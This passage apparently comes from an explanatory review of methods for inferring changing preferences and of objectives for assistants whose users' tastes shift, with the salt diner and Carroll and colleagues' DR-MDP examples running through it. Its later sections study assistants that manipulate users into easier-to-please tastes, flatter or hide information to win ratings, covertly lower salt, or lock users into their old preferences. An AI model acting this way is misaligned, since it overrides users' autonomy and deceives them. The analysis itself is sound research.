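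Instability was associated with worse predictions. Keswani and colleagues trained models on 80 per cent of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. When the researchers trained the language model GPT-2 on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points, although this model did worse overall. But someone who answered at random would also look unstable and be hard to predict.

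A better test is whether predictions get worse with time. The researchers trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the unstable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. Random answers would make the error rate high but wouldn't make it rise. The rise may have happened because people changed how they judged patients, or because they took less care as the study went on. Two weeks is also short compared with the months people take to get used to less salt, and the study can't show how quickly a model of someone's tastes would go out of date.

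### Why not let the reward change freely?

An observer could give the diner a new reward function every week. The difficulty is that this fits almost anything. Shehab and colleagues use an earlier proof that covers any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening at every step. The reward function

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

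makes that behaviour the best response, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, and $\nu$ is any function that is zero at the end of the record.

For example, suppose a woman orders mild soup with probability 80 per cent in one week, 50 per cent in the next and 20 per cent in the third. If $\nu$ is set to zero, the reward for mild soup is 1.39 higher than for salty soup in the first week, equal to it in the second and 1.39 lower in the third. These rewards fit perfectly, but they would fit just as well if she had chosen at random with the same probabilities.

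The function $\nu$ adds a bonus to the reward for being in a state and subtracts the same bonus, discounted by one step, from the reward for the step before. The two cancel out when she compares actions, so she behaves the same way whatever the size of the bonus. Infinitely many reward functions therefore fit any one pattern of behaviour.

If nothing in the state changed over the three weeks, and no week's choice affected the next, a fixed reward function could not produce those probabilities. An observer who assumes a fixed reward can therefore discover that he is wrong, but no behaviour could contradict a reward that is allowed to vary freely. Methods for inferring changing rewards therefore replace constancy with a weaker assumption about how the reward changes.

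### Slow drift and sudden switches

Ashwood and colleagues assume that rewards drift slowly. They used data from mice moving through a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. Ten mice had been kept short of water and could drink at one spot, while ten others had not been deprived and had no water in the maze. The method describes a mouse's reward with a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a fixed value. Only the weights on the maps change:

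$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}$$

where $u_k(s)$ is the value of location $s$ on map $k$, $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight on that map at time $t$, and $\epsilon_{k,t}$ is a small random change.

This reduces how much the observer has to estimate. In a simulation with 25 squares and 50 time steps, a separate reward for every square at every step would take 1,250 numbers, but two maps and their weights take only 150. Given most of 200 simulated journeys, the method closely recovered the true maps and weights. For the thirsty mice, it found one map that favoured the water and another that favoured home. For the other mice, it found a map that rewarded exploring.

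The method in the mouse study fits one time course of weights to many journeys, which is reasonable if the mice's goals change in a similar way each time they leave home. A meal-planning app would not have repeated examples like these, because the diner gets used to mild food only once. A changing weight on water also need not mean a changing reward function, because a fixed function that depends on thirst, like Keramati and Gutkin's, could produce the same journeys.

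Other methods assume that the reward stays constant for a while and then switches. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) applies this idea to mice that repeatedly chose between two options. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke et al., 2025) combines switching rewards with dependence on the past, because animals decide partly on their history. Its model described both simulated and real animal behaviour better than models that left out history. This supports including history even in models that let the reward change.

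Shehab and colleagues look for the reward function with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards, extending each period until no single reward function can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of switches.

The smallest number of switches that fits the readings may not be the true number. Suppose the app allows each of the diner's 24 readings to differ by up to 0.05 from the level for its period. It can then fit all the readings with four levels and three sudden switches, although her preferences changed a little every week. Assuming sudden switches would work much better for someone who gives up meat overnight.

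### Giving recent choices more weight

A simpler remedy is to keep updating the estimate and never let old evidence build up. In the diner's case, the app could move its estimate $m$ a fixed fraction $\mu$ of the way towards each new reading $x$:

$$m \leftarrow m + \mu(x - m)$$

The table compares this with the average of all readings so far, starting both from her first reading.

| Method | After 5 readings | After 24 readings |
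|---|---|---|
| Her real preferred level | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Average of all readings | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Fixed step of 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Fixed step of 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

A large step lets the estimate keep up with changes in her taste, but also makes it more sensitive to her slips. One unusually salty bowl, at 0.60, would raise the last estimate from 0.33 to about 0.47. With a step of 0.1, the same bowl would add only 0.02, but the estimate would lag further behind a real change. The right step depends on how fast her taste changes compared with how much her readings vary, which the app doesn't know in advance.

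*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) analyses a method for inferring a reward that jumps at random between a few forms. If the jumps are rare compared with the method's step size, the method treats the reward as nearly constant. If the two rates are similar, its estimates follow the reward as it switches. If the jumps are much more frequent, it estimates an average of the rewards, weighted by how often each occurs. If someone's taste changes with hunger several times a day, that average might not match their taste either when they are hungry or when they are full.

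The analysis also assumes that the observer has noisy measurements of the reward's slope, which is how much the reward would rise or fall if the agent acted slightly differently. Krishnamurthy is thinking of systems like an adversary's radar that adjusts itself by trial and error. An app would have to infer the slope from a diner's choices, which provide less information.

### A person who is still learning

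The diner's preference might have stayed the same all along, and her early choices might have been mistakes about what she liked. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone with a fixed reward function while she is still discovering what it rewards. Their example is a film fan who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. A method that assumes she knew her tastes from the start would treat the romantic comedies she watched early on as evidence that she likes them.

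What an observer can infer about a person's reward function depends on how that person learns. In one model, the person's average shortfall compared with the best fixed behaviour shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what the best choice is, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the full reward function. For example, a fan who ends up watching only thrillers gives little evidence of whether she prefers comedies to documentaries.

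In the other model, she keeps choosing every option some of the time, with probabilities that depend on her current estimates of their rewards. If those estimates improve fast enough, the observer can recover the true rewards from how often she chooses each option. For instance, if she ends up choosing thrillers three times as often as comedies, the difference in reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, divided by a number that measures how closely her choices follow her estimates. The observer has to know that number. Researchers don't yet know whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of accuracy.

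A model of this kind would imply that the salt diner had always liked 0.33 best and had oversalted her soup for years. Yet at the start of the trial this example is based on, people found saltier soup more pleasant when they tasted it, so it would be strange to call that preference a mistake. If she went back to salty food and came to like 0.72 again, the model would imply that she had forgotten what she really liked.

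### Building in what psychologists know

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, start from causes of change instead of general assumptions about its speed. They are interested in recommendation systems, which choose the films, songs or articles that a person comes across. In their model of mere exposure, each recommendation moves her preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards the item:

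$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma(v_t - \pi_t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is now a list of numbers describing her preferences, $v_t$ describes the item in the same terms, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the effect. With one number in each list and $\gamma$ at 0.2, this is exactly the rule for the salt diner.

Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, as a drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the system recommends. A third model, based on conditioning, moves preferences towards items that turn out better than the user expected and away from those that turn out worse. In simulations where the system always recommended the same item, preferences moved towards that item under the exposure model. Under the conditioning model they swung back and forth, because each good experience raised the user's expectations until the item fell short of them. The researchers know of no evidence of such swings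 in people and consider this a possible weakness in their formula.

A model that includes the cause of a preference change can predict what happens when that cause changes. If the adapted diner eats salty food for four weeks, the exposure rule predicts that her preferred level will rise from 0.33 to about 0.56. The tracking method has no basis for predicting a rise until her readings start to change.

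The prediction depends on the psychological models being accurate, and Curmei and colleagues didn't test theirs on real users. Their exposure rule leaves out boredom, and it would wrongly predict that a very sweet diet makes people like sweeter food. It is also hard to estimate $\gamma$ from ordinary records, since people may watch many thrillers because they already like them. Zajonc ran experiments for the same reason.

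### Data that would separate the explanations

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people with stable answers relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. A system should follow their later answers if they had worked out what mattered most to them, but their earlier answers might be a better guide if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

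Asking for reasons will help less with the diner, because she can't say why she likes milder soup. But researchers could change one thing at a time and see whether her behaviour changes with it.

| What may have changed | Test | Result if this is the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Her doctor withdraws a mistaken warning about salt | She goes back to saltier soup |
| State of the body | She salts soup when her hunger and sodium levels are the same as at the start | Her old level returns |
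| Perception | She rates saltiness and pleasantness separately | The same soup tastes saltier than before |
| Habit | She gets a shaker with larger holes | She shakes as many times as usual and oversalts her soup |
| Liking | She tastes unlabelled soups, with the other explanations ruled out | She finds milder soup more pleasant than she used to |

More than one of these may be true at once. The new shaker should also be a surprise, because after a few oversalted bowls she will learn to shake less. Researchers would need to repeat each test on the same day to measure how much her answers vary when nothing has changed.

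Some of the tests would be easy to add to an ordinary app, which could occasionally ask her how the soup tasted as well as recording how much salt she used. Other tests require control over what she eats. To find out how quickly she adapts, for instance, researchers would have to put her on saltier or milder food for weeks, which would change the preference they wanted to measure.

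## What should an assistant aim at when its user's preferences change?

An assistant that plans someone's meals also affects what she will like a few months later, so it can't just find out what she likes and serve it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either drop a safeguard she set up for this situation or overrule her current request.

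### A model with many reward functions

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary MDP has one reward function. A DR-MDP has a family of them, $R_\theta$, with one for each condition $\theta$ that the person can be in. Its transition probabilities cover the person as well as the world:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

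The assistant's action $a_t$ can therefore change both tonight's dinner and what the person will think of later dinners. Carroll and colleagues call $\theta$ a "cognitive state" and include beliefs and moods in it as well as tastes, because current methods of learning reward functions from people don't separate the three. For the salt diner, $\theta$ is just her preferred level of salt, $p$.

A policy is a rule for what the assistant does in each situation. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

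The diner's case is ambiguous because the best choice depends on which of her reward functions the assistant uses. Suppose the assistant orders either salty meals (0.72 per cent) or mild ones (0.33 per cent) each week, and a mild week brings a health benefit of 0.05. Under the reward function she has when she is used to salty food, a mild week scores $0.05 - 0.152 = -0.102$ and a salty one scores 0, so salty food every week is best. Under the one she has when she is used to mild food, a mild week scores 0.05 and a salty one −0.152, so mild food every week is best. If the health benefit were 0.2 a week, mild food would be best under both reward functions.

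Reward values alone don't determine which reward function should count. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and the assistant can nudge her to exercise, after which she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Both examples use the same rewards. Under the person's original reward function, doing nothing scores 10 and intervening scores −100, while under the new one, doing nothing scores −100 and intervening scores 100. Many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, yet a rule based only on these rewards would have to treat the two cases alike.

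Adding $\theta$ to the state also doesn't settle which day's tastes the assistant should use. The diner's fixed function, $u(c, p) = -(c - p)^2$, scores each meal by her tastes on the day she eats it, but a designer could as easily have used her tastes on the first day or the last. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring a whole history can be written as an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function, if the state records the full history and all the reward comes at the end. A fixed function is therefore always available, but only after someone has decided whose evaluation counts.

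### First, current or final tastes

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could have. Three of them differ only in which reward function scores each step:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

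where $H$ is the number of steps. The first uses the person's tastes at the start, the second her tastes at each moment, and the third her tastes at the end.

For the diner, $H$ is 52 weeks, and a year of mild meals brings health benefits worth 2.6. The taste losses come from the earlier worked example. A year of salty food scores 0 on all three objectives because her preferred level does not change.

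| Objective | Taste loss from a mild year | Total score of a mild year | What the assistant orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 7.9 | −5.3 | Salty food |
| Real-time | 0.42 | +2.2 | Mild food |
| Final | Almost 0 | +2.6 | Mild food |

The two objectives that favour mild food seem to give the better answer here, but only because mild food is healthier. Without that benefit, a year of mild food and a year of salty food would score almost the same by her final tastes, because she would have got used to whichever food the assistant ordered.

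### Making people easier to please

An assistant with the real-time objective can raise its score by improving what it offers or by changing the person so that the same things score higher. In Bob's case, ten steps of doing nothing score 100 in total. Ten steps of conspiracy theories score 800, because the first scores −100 under Bob's original reward function and the other nine score 100 each. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

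A real-time assistant may even do something that the person never wants. In another of their examples, a person originally scores being left alone at 5 and interference at 0. Interference changes her so that she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone both before and after the change. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone scores 50, while interfering for the first nine and then leaving her alone scores $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$.

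The assistant gets this result by treating a 20 after the change as worth more than a 5 before it. The diner's food choices can't confirm this comparison, as the term $g(p)$ showed earlier. Suppose people who prefer more than 0.5 per cent salt score every week of meals 0.1 higher. That would add 5.2 to a salty year but only 0.4 to a mild one, since her preferred level falls below 0.5 after four weeks. The real-time assistant would then keep her on salty food because of a difference that nobody could detect from her choices.

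The final objective gives the assistant even more freedom, because what the person thought along the way doesn't count. Over a single step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare responses after reading them. A chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding information, as well as by giving a better answer. Similarly, Alice's assistant might soothe her health worries until she was content with fast food.

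### Keeping people as they were

An assistant that aims at the person's initial tastes can stop her from changing, even though this aim might seem to remove its reason to influence her. Suppose the diner stays with a friend for eight weeks, eats mild food and comes home with a preferred level of about 0.40. An assistant with the initial objective still scores a mild week at −0.102 and a salty one at 0, so it orders salty food until her old taste returns. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking her again every year might not help, because the assistant's meals could have restored her old preference by then.

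An assistant that optimises for its user's initial preferences can also cause the user to lose them. In an example based on Derek Parfit's would-be poet, Derek wants above all to write poetry but isn't pursuing it. His assistant can motivate him to start, and it should do so according to his current reward function. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

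Carroll and colleagues show both dangers in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person cares about the team's score, and also gets $\theta$ points of enjoyment for delivering an onion and $1 - \theta$ for delivering a plate. Doing a task makes her like it more. Each time she delivers an onion, $\theta$ moves halfway towards 1, and each time she delivers a plate, it moves halfway towards 0.

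Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0, so she enjoys only plates. If she loved onions, she could get up to 3 points of enjoyment from each soup, compared with 1 from plates. A real-time robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until she carries onions. A robot with the initial objective has a reason to stop her from ever delivering an onion, because one delivery would raise $\theta$ to 0.5 and she would start to want a different role. Neither robot lets her try both tasks and find out what she comes to like.

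### Five more cautious objectives

The other five objectives are mostly meant to limit the assistant's influence. The table is for a diner who would eat salty food if the assistant did nothing.

| Objective | How it judges a policy | What the diner gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the tastes she would have had at each time if the assistant had done nothing | Salty food | It can't count an improvement on those tastes |
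| Constrained real-time | By her tastes at each moment, but only if they develop as they would have without the assistant | Salty food | Doing nothing may be the only policy allowed |
| Myopic | By her present tastes, one step at a time | Salty food | Some influence pays off within one step |
| Privileged | By one reward function chosen in advance as the right one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
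| ParetoUD | By every reward function she could have | Salty food | One objection can block a change |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, limits the assistant to policies that are unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that they do at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person could have. Among these, the assistant must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other does better by one reward function without doing worse by another. Mild food is not UD, because a year of it would score −5.3 by the diner's original tastes. If the health benefit were 0.2 a week, mild food would be UD and the assistant would order it.

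Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD as too conservative and write that inaction always satisfies it. By Carroll and colleagues' definitions, inaction always meets the first part but not always the second. With a benefit of 0.2, it would fail the second because mild food would be better by every reward function. But the criticism that ParetoUD is too conservative is fair when the reward functions disagree strongly, and Carroll and colleagues make it too.

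The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk encouraging influence that people would object to or are too cautious to be much use. Its examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would with real users. The paper also assumes that the assistant already knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change. A real assistant would have to infer these from changing behaviour, which adds the errors described in the previous section.

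### How far ahead the assistant plans

The same objective can lead to different actions depending on how far ahead the assistant plans. An assistant with the real-time objective switches the diner to mild food only if it plans at least nine weeks ahead. Over eight weeks, the health benefits of switching total 0.40 and the taste losses total 0.41, so the assistant keeps her on salty food. A ninth week raises the benefits to 0.45, while the losses stay at about 0.41.

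Limiting how far ahead an assistant plans can therefore prevent it from influencing its user, whether that influence would be good or bad. If Bob's assistant plans two steps ahead, it has no reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, since that would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20. If it plans three steps ahead, turning him into one would score 100 and doing nothing would score 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models in which the person can change once and not change back. If the assistant could get a higher average score after the change than it ever could before, and it plans far enough ahead, making the change will always score higher under the real-time objective.

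Planning only a short way ahead causes different problems. A misleading headline gets a click now, but users gradually learn to distrust the site. A system that optimizes only for the next click will keep showing such headlines, while one that plans further ahead may stop. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube tried longer planning. But longer planning could also lead a system to find ways to make people addicted, so a designer who adopts it may replace one kind of influence with another.

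It isn't always obvious how far ahead a system plans. YouTube at one time chose each recommendation for its effect on how long a person would watch over the whole session. Such a system picks one video at a time, but it can learn which first videos lead to long sessions.

### Change without the assistant

Three of the cautious objectives compare the assistant's actions with "natural" change, which Carroll and colleagues define as how the person's reward function would develop if the assistant did nothing. By their definitions, an assistant influences the person if its policy makes her reward function develop differently from this, and an objective gives an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences her, even if only as a side effect.

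This baseline works well for changes that come with growing up. Suppose parents let an assistant order drinks for their nine-year-old. Children usually prefer sweeter drinks than adults, so an assistant that used her initial tastes would still order drinks too sweet for her at 25. One that used the natural-shifts objective would order less sugary drinks as she grew up. She will grow up whatever it orders, so the tastes she would have had without it are fairly well defined.

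The baseline works poorly for habituation, because the diner's tastes depend on what she eats, and she has to eat something even when the assistant doesn't order for her. Suppose she then uses the office canteen. If the canteen serves salty food, her tastes without the assistant stay at 0.72, and a mild year scores −5.3 on the natural-shifts objective. If the canteen has switched to mild food, her tastes would have fallen towards 0.33 anyway, so a mild year scores +2.2 and a salty one −6.8. The canteen's menu therefore reverses what the assistant should order, even though the diner is the same at the start.

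The constrained and ParetoUD objectives also preserve the caterer's influence, though nobody has asked whether that influence was legitimate. They were meant to stop the assistant from imposing its own idea of good taste. Franklin and colleagues treat "choice architecture", the physical and social surroundings in which people act, as a cause of preferences as well as behaviour. Shops and menus already shape what people like to eat, often in the interest of whoever sells the food. If many people used assistants, shops would stock what the assistants ordered, which would partly shape the tastes of people who didn't use one.

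Carroll and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In their example of misleading headlines, a website has to show something, so they count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline that suits the setting, so a designer could compare an AI tutor's effect on a student with a human tutor's. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide for someone whose present course involves addiction.

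Instead of forbidding influence, Kanwal and Tran would limit it. At each time $t$, they measure the distance between the preferences expected with the assistant and those expected under the baseline:

$$\Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B$$

Kanwal and Tran mean the first limit to control the speed of change and the second to control the total. But as written, the first limits how far a person can ever move from the baseline, however slowly she moves, and the second counts the same change again every week that it lasts. If the baseline keeps the diner at 0.72 and she settles at 0.33, she adds another 0.39 to the total each week. A lasting, harmless new taste would eventually exceed any fixed limit on the total, while a sharp push that wore off quickly might not. They present their formulas as a sketch and have not tested them, so a designer could instead limit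 the change in $\Delta$ from one week to the next.

### Asking the person about the change itself

The diner might prefer salty soup and still wish that she liked mild soup. Franklin and colleagues call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference, and they think an account of acceptable preference change has to include meta-preferences. A DR-MDP can't express the diner's wish directly, because its reward functions don't score changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. If the diner's present tastes gave 6 points to becoming someone who likes mild food, a mild year would rise from −5.3 to +0.7, and even the initial objective would favour it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

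People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's argument that hidden influence interferes with a person's autonomy, because she can't correctly understand why she has the preferences it produces. Suppose the assistant could reduce the salt in the diner's food from 0.72 to 0.33 per cent in eight cuts of about 9 per cent, each probably too small for her to notice. She might never miss the salt, and her health would improve. On Colburn's argument, the assistant would still have wronged her, though it could easily avoid this by telling her the plan.

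Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, and in a series of posts called *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A designer who worries only about manipulation may neglect the second requirement and build an assistant that keeps people as they are. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, similarly favours systems that respond to gradual change over ones that rely on a snapshot of people's preferences. But responding to change is only reassuring if the change was legitimate, since an assistant could make its user easier to please and then serve her new tastes.

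A reasonable test would be to ask the diner both before and after a trial of mild food whether she wants the change. The assistant could propose four weeks of mild meals, which would leave her about 0.41 worse off by her initial tastes, even after counting the health benefit. Asking her only at the end would prove little, because her preferred salt level falls far enough within two weeks for her to favour mild food. The assistant should therefore tell her at the start that the trial will probably change her answer. If she agrees knowing this, and is still content afterwards, the decision rests on both her old tastes and her new ones. She can also go back to salty food if she changes her mind.

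Asking Alice twice doesn't settle her case, since she has already given two opposite answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role and agreed by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. A good dietitian might remind Alice of what she had asked for, check that nothing was wrong, and then let her choose her own dinner. This standard doesn't require adding up the scores of the earlier and later Alice. People would still disagree about some standards, such as how long an assistant should hold someone to a promise she made to herself. But Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help one another acceptably as their preferences change, without any agreed theory of what would be best.
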